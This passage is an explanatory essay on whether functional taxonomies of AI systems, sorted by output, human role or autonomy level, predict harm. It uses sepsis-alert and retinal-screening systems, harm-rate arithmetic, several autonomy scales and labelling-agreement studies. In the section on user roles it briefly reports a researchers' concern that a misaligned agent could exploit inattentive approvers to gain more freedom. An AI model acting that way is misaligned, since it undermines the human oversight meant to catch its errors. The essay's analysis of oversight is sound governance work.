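# Do functional taxonomies of AI systems predict which ones cause harm?

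## What is a functional taxonomy, and what would it mean for one to predict harm?

A functional taxonomy of AI systems sorts them by what they do or how people operate them: whether a system produces a forecast, a text or a decision, whether it advises a person or acts by itself, and how much it does before a person steps in. A system's class does not depend on how engineers built it (as a neural network or a list of hand-written rules, for example) or where people use it, such as in a bank or a hospital. Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies all use functional taxonomies, and they often treat a system's class as a stand-in for its risk. That only makes sense if systems in some classes do more harm, or worse harm, than systems in others.

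A taxonomy that sorts AI systems by who takes the final step would separate two systems from American medicine. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, estimates whether a hospital patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high score alerts the staff, who decide what to do. The taxonomy therefore groups it with the systems that advise. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, and reports whether the patient has the disease. No clinician needs to look at the photographs, so the taxonomy groups it with the systems that act.

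The two systems have very different testing histories, which complicates the obvious guess that IDx-DR is the more dangerous because a doctor can ignore a bad alert but no one checks IDx-DR's results for a missed diagnosis. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The team, which included people from the system's maker, decided in advance that IDx-DR had to detect more than 85% of the people with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018, partly because of those results.

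The advisory system was widely used before its outside test. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its model by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that nobody had by then published an independent test of that version across several health systems. They then ran one on 227,091 hospital visits. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The first version, which more than 100 health-care organisations were still running in August 2025, was weaker. It caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alerts were right, according to earlier research summarised in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

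These figures measure accuracy and don't count injured patients, so they can't show which of the two systems does more harm, let alone which class does. Answering that requires defining the terms more precisely.

### Advisory and acting systems, incidents, hazards and exposure

An advisory system's output takes effect only when a person acts on it, while an acting system acts without a person taking the final step. Epic's alert is advisory because it does nothing for a patient until a clinician orders a test or a drug. IDx-DR is labelled "autonomous" but doesn't fit neatly into either category. An eye specialist sees everyone it refers, so a person checks for false positives before any treatment, but a patient with a false negative goes home without anyone having looked at the pictures.

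*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use (including deliberate misuse) or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss.

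The same fault in an AI system can cause harm or not, depending on the circumstances. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and hits a pedestrian, harm has occurred. If the pedestrian jumps aside, it is a near miss, and if the crossing is empty, there is only a known fault that could hurt someone another day. The OECD definition counts only the collision as an incident, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes "near harm", as *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains. Two counts of "incidents" may therefore cover different kinds of events.

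*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. Exposure is the denominator of any harm rate, so its unit matters. IDx-DR is used in more than 1,000 clinics, according to its maker (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, 2026). Epic's model is used at fewer sites (731 hospitals), but it scores every emergency and admitted patient there repeatedly. The median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 scores. The two systems could easily rank differently depending on whether errors are counted per site, per patient or per score.

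### Predictive validity, with numbers

Predictive validity is how well classes assigned to systems in advance distinguish those that later cause harm from those that don't. The classes must be assigned in advance because someone who classifies a system after reading about an accident already knows it caused harm.

Suppose a regulator sorts 1,000 systems and puts 250 of them in a "high" class. Over the following years 100 of the 1,000 cause harm, and 30 of those 100 come from the high class.

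| | "High" class | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Systems that caused harm | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Harm rate | 12% | 9.3% | 10% |
| Share of harmful systems | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Lift | 1.2 | 0.93 | 1 |

A class's harm rate is the share of its systems that are harmful. Its lift is its share of all harmful systems divided by its share of all systems, here 30% ÷ 25% = 1.2. Dividing the class's harm rate by the overall rate (12% ÷ 10%) gives the same number. A lift of 1 means that knowing a system is in the class doesn't help predict harm. A class of this size would reach its maximum lift of 4 if it contained all 100 harmful systems.

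It isn't clear from these numbers that the class predicts harm at all, even though high-class systems cause harm 29% more often than the rest. If the regulator had picked 250 systems at random, they would have included 25 harmful ones on average, and 30 or more about one time in seven.

The sepsis model shows what lift a real predictor can reach, though it flags patients rather than systems. Its lift is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis divided by the share among all patients in the analysis. This was about 3 at Michigan (13% against 4.1%) and about 11 at MetroHealth in Cleveland (20% against 1.8%). These figures are only roughly comparable with 1.2, since a small flagged group can reach a higher lift than a large one. Wong and colleagues described even this performance as a low rate of correct alerts with a high alert burden.

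Another measure is the share of harmful systems that fall in the high-risk class, which is 30%. The other 70 harmful systems are in the low-risk class, mostly because that class is three times as large. A class can therefore have a higher rate of harm and still contain a minority of the harmful systems. The same problem appeared in *Predicting self-harm in prisoners*, a study of 542 people entering prison, where 11 of the 17 cases of self-harm occurred among people whom the unadjusted version of the screening tool had rated low-risk.

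### How often, how badly, and what kind

Calling a class "riskier" may mean that its members cause harm more often, cause worse harm, or cause a different kind of harm. People confuse these claims without noticing, and the ordinary definition of risk makes this easy. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, for instance, defines risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences, so a single "risk level" can describe frequent minor harm or rare catastrophic harm.

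The worked example measures only how often systems cause harm, not how severe the harm is. If each of the 30 harmful systems in the high class had killed someone, and the other 70 harmful systems had only lost their users some money, the lift for harm of any sort would still be 1.2. The lift for deaths would be 4, the maximum, because the high class would contain every fatal system. A regulator who cared mainly about deaths would find the scheme very useful, even though it barely predicts harm overall.

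Recorded incidents vary widely in severity. Hoffmann and Frase discuss both the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, and an automatic camera at a Scottish football ground that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. It is debatable whether the camera harmed anybody, but a plain count of incidents would give it as much weight as a crash. Perset and Aranda therefore distinguish "serious" incidents, such as deaths, and "disasters" that may overwhelm a community's ability to cope. The MIT AI Incident Tracker is more detailed. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes its data as containing 30 severity ratings for each of 1,498 incidents, with separate ratings for different kinds of harm.

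The kind of harm is probably the easiest of the three to predict from function. In introducing its framework for classifying AI systems, OECD (2022) observed that virtual assistants, self-driving vehicles and video recommendations for children have very different risks. We don't need incident data to know that a car can run over a child and a video recommender can't. Knowing the kind of harm helps in deciding which expert should examine a system, but not in deciding whether that system needs examining more than another.

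### Regulation can hide harm, and popularity can inflate it

Even a careful count of harm can mislead us about how dangerous a class of systems is, because people respond to risk. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors knew this and treated those patients aggressively, which brought their death rate below average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given asthma patients lower priority and taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

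A class of AI systems can look safe for the same reason. If medical systems that act turned out to cause few injuries, that might be because acting is safe, or because the FDA had authorised them only after trials like the one for IDx-DR. Dropping the trials because of the good record would repeat the asthma mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the same effect can make a good warning look like a false one. A model warns that a patient's blood pressure will collapse, the staff give fluids and a steroid, the pressure holds, and the warning is recorded as an error.

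Close scrutiny can also raise the number of recorded harms, because inspectors find harms that would otherwise go unrecorded. In either case, harm records made under today's rules are evidence of how a class of systems behaves under those rules. Researchers would need to compare similar systems under different degrees of scrutiny to learn how the class would behave without them.

The opposite error is to judge a class dangerous because its members are widely used. Paeth and colleagues point out that when a chatbot has millions of users, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in roughly 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million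 of the 2025 ones. The number of bad replies rose about 1.7-fold, but their rate fell from about 60% to 33% because the number of conversations tripled. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Chatbots were probably becoming less dangerous per conversation, but someone reading only the database would have concluded that they were becoming much more dangerous.

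"Probably" is about right, because the estimates extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, they count bad replies, not injuries, and Mengesha and colleagues' own model gives only 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per use did not. Uneven reporting adds to the uncertainty, since incident databases draw on news coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem with their own 9,001 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*.

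A proper test would have to deal with all of this at once. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) predicts that harm is more likely at higher levels of automation, and lists the data needed to test this. The test would need more than 500 incidents from several industries, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. Experts in each field would have to code the automation levels and agree well beyond chance. The data would also have to include the size of each loss and the number of deployments the incidents came from. The paper leaves the test to future work.

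### What a class is good for if it predicts little

Defenders of functional taxonomies can reasonably reply to a lift of 1.2 that the taxonomies have uses besides forecasting, such as assigning duties. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary, reports that the maker of IDx-DR assumes liability for its performance because the system is fully autonomous, and that the American Medical Association's policy on AI now requires this. The case for that rule is that when no clinician reads the image, someone else has to answer for a mistake, and this holds however often IDx-DR errs compared with an advisory system.

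A taxonomy can also supply a shared vocabulary. The OECD presents its framework as a way to support a common understanding of AI, registries of systems, sector-specific rules and incident reporting. It also describes the framework as a basis for a future risk-assessment framework, which is a more modest aim than ranking systems by danger. The vocabulary has to come first, because people must sort systems into classes and count them before they can calculate a class's lift.

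The reply works for liability and for registries. It fails when a regulator uses the class to decide which systems to inspect, because that decision relies on a prediction of where the harm will be. In the worked example, a regulator who can inspect 250 systems will reach 30 of the 100 harmful ones by following the class, and about 25 by choosing at random.

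## Which schemes are in use, and why should their classes differ in risk?

People sort AI systems by output, by who takes the final step and by autonomy. Each method is based on a different idea of how harm happens, but the people who use the classes rarely state that idea. The organisation behind the best-known scheme, the six levels of driving automation, says its levels are not a ranking.

### Sorting by output

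The OECD's current definition of an AI system and the EU's AI Act list the same four kinds of output: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Both introduce them with "such as", so the list isn't exhaustive, and its main legal use is to settle what counts as AI. The Act's risk tiers depend mostly on a system's purpose, so making decisions instead of predictions doesn't by itself bring heavier duties. A few duties do depend on function. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial.

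Three of the four words nevertheless suggest an order. If a bank's system predicts that a customer will default, the loan officer still has to work out what to do. If it recommends a refusal, the officer only has to agree, and if it decides, the officer plays no part. Risk seems to grow from prediction to decision because less human judgement stands between the output and its effect. The fourth word, content, doesn't fit this order, since a faked recording of a politician can do damage without recommending or deciding anything. The list therefore mixes two criteria, how close an output is to an effect and what form the output takes.

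OECD's 2022 framework is more detailed. It has seven types of task, and OECD notes for each what policymakers should consider.

| Task | OECD's examples | What OECD raises |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Facial recognition, handwriting | Biased data, human rights, adversarial attacks |
| Event detection | Fraud detection | Monitoring of individuals |
| Forecasting | Predicting failures or behaviour | Accountability, perhaps a human in the loop |
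| Personalisation | Film and shopping recommendations | Echo chambers, disinformation, self-determination |
| Interaction support | Chatbots, voice assistants | Privacy, disclosure that it's a machine, jobs |
| Goal-driven optimisation | Game playing, bidding for adverts | Drift from intended behaviour if the goal is badly defined |
| Reasoning with knowledge structures | Diagnosis, recruitment, legal argument | Benefits only, such as simulating scenarios |

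The table is based on the idea that each task goes wrong in its own way. A face recogniser trained on unrepresentative pictures misidentifies people, and an optimiser with a badly defined goal pursues the wrong thing. Each failure could plausibly lead to a particular kind of harm, but that gives no reason to expect more harm from one row than from another. This is clearest in the last row, where the OECD names only benefits for reasoning systems, although its examples include recruitment and diagnosis, in which a mistake can leave people without jobs or damage their health.

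In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, the OECD classed content generation as a "composite" of recognition and forecasting rather than as one of the seven tasks. It warned that composites may raise different concerns from single-task systems, and that errors can multiply when one model's output feeds another. Chatbots, image generators and agents would all count as composites today, so the seven tasks describe the parts of a modern system better than they describe the system as a whole.

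### Sorting by who takes the final step

Engineers often divide a system's work into perception, decision and action. Advisory and acting systems differ in who or what performs the action. In the OECD's version, a model turns its input into an outcome, and an "actuator", which can be a person or a machine, then acts on that outcome.

If a bank connects its fraud detector to a mechanism that freezes accounts, the OECD counts the combination as a control system, though the detection may work exactly as before. When the detector wrongly flags a payment, an analyst who reads the alert might call the customer, whereas the automatic version leaves the customer unable to pay for their shopping. The assumption is that the lack of a human check causes the harm. Advisory systems are safer for this reason only if people do catch the errors.

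OECD also distinguishes four degrees of "action autonomy", using a typology that Endsley developed in aviation in 1987:

- With no autonomy, the system can't act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it.
- With low autonomy, the system acts if a person agrees.
- With medium autonomy, it acts unless a person vetoes the action.
- With high autonomy, it acts without human involvement.

When nobody responds, a system with low autonomy does nothing, while one with medium autonomy goes ahead. The OECD is concerned only about high autonomy, particularly in critical activities or where human rights are at stake.

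The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* use a simpler version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose annotators label incidents by how autonomously the system was operating. CSET has three levels and, unlike most other schemes, gives the most autonomous systems the lowest number. A level 1 system operates with no simultaneous human oversight, a level 2 system operates while a person watches and can override it, and a level 3 system makes suggestions that a person chooses whether to follow.

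Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the distinction legal force. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 therefore depends on both a system's function and the stakes of its decisions. It doesn't cover a spam filter that discards a newsletter without human review, because that has no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone.

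It can be hard to say which side of this line a system is on. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and leaves the lending to banks. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The same score could therefore be advice at a bank that investigates every applicant and a decision at one that doesn't.

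### Sorting by level of autonomy

Autonomy scales are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for internal use, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. In the best-known wording, the computer offers no help at level 1, lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 it acts before telling the person. It always reports what it did at level 7, reports if asked at level 8, and reports if it judges that necessary at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person. As the levels rise, the person first loses the ability to stop an action, and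 then the assurance of finding out in time to repair any damage.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2000 that automation should be rated separately for each stage of a task, not with a single number. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The Epic sepsis model is highly automated in the first two stages and leaves selecting and carrying out a treatment to hospital staff. The paper first judges a design by its effect on the human operator. People who only watch a machine may trust it too much, lose track of the situation and get out of practice. More automation can therefore make the human backup worse even when the machine is reliable.

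SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of driving automation by who does which part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding to the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system (one each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
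| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | Person, when asked | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, so the level in use at any moment depends on which feature the driver has switched on. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it only intervenes for a moment. The manufacturer assigns levels according to what it designed each feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still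 counts as the person ready to take over under the taxonomy.

SAE International calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are names and not ranks. They would rank risk poorly anyway, because they leave out where the car drives. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, and a robotaxi in city traffic can also be Level 4. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 must therefore include its operating conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather.

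Danger also may not rise steadily from one level to the next. At Level 2 a person has to supervise a system that usually works without help, and at Level 3 the person can stop supervising but has to take over on request. Both levels require the kind of readiness that Parasuraman and colleagues expected automation to erode, while Level 4 doesn't. If inattention causes most of the harm, the middle levels would be the most dangerous.

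Researchers have since written similar scales for AI in general. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, describe the role that the AI plays. Level 0 is no AI, and at levels 1 to 5 the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent that works with full autonomy. They attach example risks to each level:

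- Tools may cause people to lose skills.
- Consultants may bring over-trust, radicalisation and targeted manipulation.
- Collaborators may lead people into one-sided emotional attachments.
- Experts may displace workers on a mass scale.
- Agents may pursue the wrong goals or concentrate power.

Some of these risks come from the examples rather than from the level. Level 2 includes both entertainment recommenders and models that write code. A recommender might radicalise someone, but it's hard to see how a code generator would. Morris and colleagues note that the interface, task, scenario and user also substantially affect risk.

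*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls the running of a program. The levels range from a model whose output has no influence on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. At higher levels, users provide less input and developers write less of the code.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that scales for agents also differ in whether they describe the agent or its user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels, adapted from the driving levels, measure which tasks an agent can do without its user, and Morris and colleagues classify the agent's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang classify the user's role.

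### User roles and autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to operate without its user, and treats this as a design choice separate from what the agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can be highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

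To show that the choice is real, they imagine five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and computer. The user asks each one to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

1. As an operator, the user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code, but doesn't carry out an action unless the user asks for it or approves it.
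2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan and divides up the work. The user can change the agent's part or take it over at any point.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice. The agent plans and does most of the work, and checks with the user which literature to explore. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take control.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something consequential.
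5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent does everything else, including working its way around obstacles.

The way harm arises also changes between levels. At level 4, approvers may stop paying attention and accept whatever the agent proposes, and Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more freedom. Agents at this level may also store passwords, which makes them attractive to attackers. At level 5, small errors can compound over many steps because nobody corrects them.

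Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work, level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, and caution about level 5 outside closed environments. This advice is sensible, but it would complicate any later test of whether the levels predict harm. If developers followed it, level 4 agents would mostly do low-stakes work, and harm records could make them look safer than level 1 agents.

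They also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent doesn't exceed the claimed level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. The certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one environment, so it could lapse if, for example, the developer gave the agent a new tool for changing a database. The developer would then have to apply again.

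Unlike SAE International, Feng and colleagues think testers can measure a system's level. They suggest starting an agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a standby user first gives approvals, then advice, and becomes steadily more involved until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed.

This test doesn't quite match Feng and colleagues' definition, because it partly measures ability, which they wanted to separate from autonomy. An agent could get a higher level just because the tasks were easier or the required success rate was lower, even if its developers hadn't changed how often it consults its user. An agent that never asks for help but often fails could get a low level.

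### One coding agent under every scheme

A company might use an agent to fix bugs in its software. A programmer describes a bug, and the agent finds the cause, edits a private copy of the code and runs tests. It then asks the programmer for permission to put the fix into the live product. Later the company removes the approval step. The agent now puts each fix into the live product and reports it afterwards, and the programmer can only read the reports and shut the agent down.

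Applying the schemes to both versions gives the following results. Some are judgement calls.

| Scheme | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's output types | Content, arguably decisions | Same |
| OECD's tasks | Composite of several tasks | Same |
| OECD's action autonomy | Low | High |
| CSET | 3 (least autonomous) | 1 (most autonomous) |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
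| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High until the action stage, then medium | High at all four stages |
| SAE International | Not a vehicle | Not a vehicle |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 of 5 | 4 or 5 of 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | 2 or 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Top level | Top level |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With approval switched on, the agent is in CSET's least autonomous class, one level below the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, and at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. These ratings are compatible because they describe different things. CSET's reflects the programmer's final say, and Feng and colleagues' reflects how little the programmer did before that. Mitchell and colleagues' reflects the agent's writing and running code, regardless of what happens to the fix afterwards.

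Switching off the approval step changes the agent's class in most of the autonomy schemes but not its output type, its tasks or its place on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. If this makes the agent more likely to break the live product, the classes that stay the same don't reflect the added risk. Article 22 doesn't capture it either, because an ordinary bug fix isn't a decision about a person.

Even a single scheme can classify the same agent in more than one way. The agent fits Morris and colleagues' level 2, where they put code-generating models in 2023, because it acts only when the programmer calls on it. It also fits their level 4, because it does most of the work while the programmer gives feedback. OECD's "low" autonomy applies only to the live product, because the agent edits and tests its private copy without asking anyone. Coding products also differ from one another. In June 2025,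 Feng and colleagues placed GitHub Copilot Agent and Replit Agent at level 3, and Devin and SWE-agent at level 4.

The schemes' shared terms add to the confusion. Morris and colleagues call the AI a "consultant" at level 2, while Feng and colleagues use the word for the human at level 3. "Collaborator" is a level 3 term in Morris and colleagues' scheme and a level 2 term in Feng and colleagues'.

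OECD (2022) had a similar problem when it classified GPT-3, a language model that produces text. GPT-3 fell under five of the seven tasks: recognition, personalisation, interaction support, goal-driven optimisation and reasoning. OECD gave it low action autonomy because a person had to act on the text. By OECD's definitions, "no autonomy" would have fitted at least as well, since GPT-3 couldn't act on its text even with permission.

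The classes in the table would stay the same if the company made drug-dosing software for hospitals instead of a website for stamp collectors. The OECD's framework records the sector and whether the system affects critical activities, but separately from task and autonomy. Feng and colleagues' certificates would likewise list the agent's environment alongside its level.

### Which schemes claim to rank risk?

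Mitchell and colleagues make the most direct claim, that risk rises with each level because people cede more control to the system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Article 22 assumes, more narrowly, that significant decisions about people need extra protection when no human takes part.

The other schemes are mostly descriptive. OECD lists concerns for its seven tasks but doesn't rank them, and CSET's levels record how a system was operating when something went wrong. Morris and colleagues mainly claim that new kinds of risk appear at each level, which doesn't imply that harm becomes more frequent.

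The argument that losing human control raises risk is reasonable wherever that control prevents harm. But users can also make things worse. Feng and colleagues give the example of information too complex for users to follow. Users who intervene in that situation may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Whether oversight removes more errors than it adds presumably varies with the task and the person, so a higher level of autonomy needn't always mean more risk.

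Company safety policies often treat autonomy as an ability of the model. Feng and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind set risk thresholds based on whether a model could complete certain multi-step tasks, such as AI research, autonomously. A model could cross such a threshold even if every product built on it asked for permission at each step.

Feng and colleagues object that this can exaggerate the difference between two agents. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself, while another can do so only after its user clicks "approve". A policy that tests for unaided success would treat the first as more dangerous, even though the two differ by only a click and pose similar risks. The objection is good, but it also applies to their own levels as a measure of risk, since the first agent would be at level 5 and the second at level 4.

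*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the driving levels as an example of how such scales can form a basis for regulation in a safety-critical field. The levels can give regulators a common language, but a regulator who uses them to decide which cars are dangerous is relying on a ranking that SAE International explicitly disclaims.

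## Do people agree on which class a system belongs in?

A class can only predict harm if people put the right systems in it, and they often disagree about which systems belong there. Even with a single reader applying the scheme, the coding agent fitted two of Morris and colleagues' levels at once. When several people give the same system different labels, at least some of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label mixes safe and dangerous systems in the same class.

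### What wrong labels do to harm rates

Mislabeling systems can shrink the measured difference in harm between classes. Suppose two classes are equally large, and 10% of the systems in the higher-risk class cause harm, against 2% in the lower-risk class. If reviewers mislabel 30% of each class, the group labeled higher-risk is 70% higher-risk systems and 30% lower-risk ones, so its harm rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%. The other group's rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. The mislabeling reduces a fivefold difference to a factor of 1.7, and the higher-risk class's lift over the overall harm rate falls from 1.67 to 1.27. A researcher would need roughly six times as many systems to detect the remaining difference.

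In practice nobody has a list of the true labels, so researchers ask two people to label the same systems and calculate kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds chance and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. If each person gets 30% of labels wrong, independently of the other, they agree on 58% of systems (both are right about 49% and both wrong about 9%). Tossing coins would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (58 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.16.

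| Wrong labels | Kappa | Observed harm rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10% and 2% | 5 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 9.6% and 2.4% | 4 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 9.2% and 2.8% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 8.4% and 3.6% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 7.6% and 4.4% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 6% and 6% | 1 |

In this example, the observed gap between the two rates is the true gap times the square root of kappa. A kappa of 0.64, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement, still reduces a fivefold difference to a 3.3-fold one.

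The table is based on the optimistic assumption that coders make their mistakes at random. Two coders who share a misconception can agree perfectly and both be wrong. A coder who has read about an accident may also call the system involved more autonomous because of it, which would exaggerate the difference between the classes rather than hide it.

### The CSET survey experiment

The most direct test of whether people can apply these schemes is CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), which recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read short descriptions of systems, including a missile defence system, a credit scorer and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and made 1,831 classifications. Each person used one of four frameworks, three of which CSET developed in discussions with the US Department of Homeland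 Security. The other was an early version of the OECD's framework.

| Framework | Autonomy levels | Other features to classify |
|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | Impact |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | Impact |
| C | Action, decision, perception | Impact |
| D | High, medium, low, none | Impact and seven more, such as sector and task |

Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and accurate if that level also matched the experts' choice. Framework C did best of the three short frameworks. Its users gave five of eight systems a consistent impact level, but only two of eight a consistent autonomy level. Individual users' choices matched the experts' for 73% of impact levels and 48% of autonomy levels. Random guessing among the three autonomy levels would have matched about a third of the time.

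Agreement also varied greatly from system to system. Under Frameworks B and C, 94% of pairs of respondents agreed on the missile defence system's impact. Under Framework A, only 28% of pairs agreed on the autonomy of a system that helps aircraft crews spot people in the sea. Choosing at random among the four levels would have produced 25% agreement.

Framework D's users agreed on the autonomy level of only one system, and their answer differed from the experts'. The system, Caster, predicts harmful interactions between drugs and leaves scientists to evaluate the predictions. Of the users, 76% chose "medium", while the experts had chosen "low". The experts aren't infallible either, since they disagreed among themselves about some systems and Aiken had to settle on one answer for each. Framework D's users did better at identifying a system's tasks, such as recognition or forecasting, but they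 could tick as many tasks as they liked, which made it easier to include a correct one.

The results depend heavily on the 65% threshold. When Aiken lowered it to a bare majority, the share of systems with a consistent autonomy level more than doubled under Frameworks B and C and tripled under D. OECD (2021), a set of early notes on the test of Framework D, counted simple majorities, which probably explains why it listed autonomy among the features that people classified well. For a company classifying its own product, the 48% individual accuracy is more relevant, because the company doesn't poll hundreds of people. That figure doesn't depend on the threshold.

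Impact may have been easier to judge because it calls on everyday knowledge. Most people know that missiles kill, but to judge autonomy they need to know what happens between a system's output and its effect. CSET's *Classifying AI Systems Survey Instrument* also defines a low-impact decision partly as one "unlikely to cause any significant or permanent damage", so anyone who picks that level is already predicting harm rather than labelling the system's function. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which catalogues 1,331 AI incidents involving children, reports a similar pattern. Its coders reached acceptable agreement on what harm had occurred but only moderate agreement on how the system had failed.

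### Why "action" may work better than "high"

The sea-rescue system scans video and flags possible boats and swimmers for the crew to evaluate. In Framework C, a system's level is the last step it completes without a person, so this one fits "perception". To call its autonomy "medium", a respondent has to compare it with other systems, and someone thinking of a spreadsheet will answer differently from someone thinking of a self-driving car.

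That is a good reason to expect descriptive labels to help, and Aiken lists their advantage among the main findings, but the evidence for it is weaker than this implies. Compared with Framework A, Framework C also had shorter definitions and no "no autonomy" level, and Aiken partly credits those changes. Framework B had both changes but kept vague labels, and it came close to C on autonomy. Comparing B with C is the best test of the labels, because respondents in the same round were randomly given one or the other, and it suggests that the labels contributed little.

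A simpler aid, a one-page summary of the levels, had a clearer effect. Half the people using Framework A could consult it while they worked, and they were significantly more accurate than the other half, who matched the experts on only 43% of features.

### What lay readers and short descriptions can't tell us

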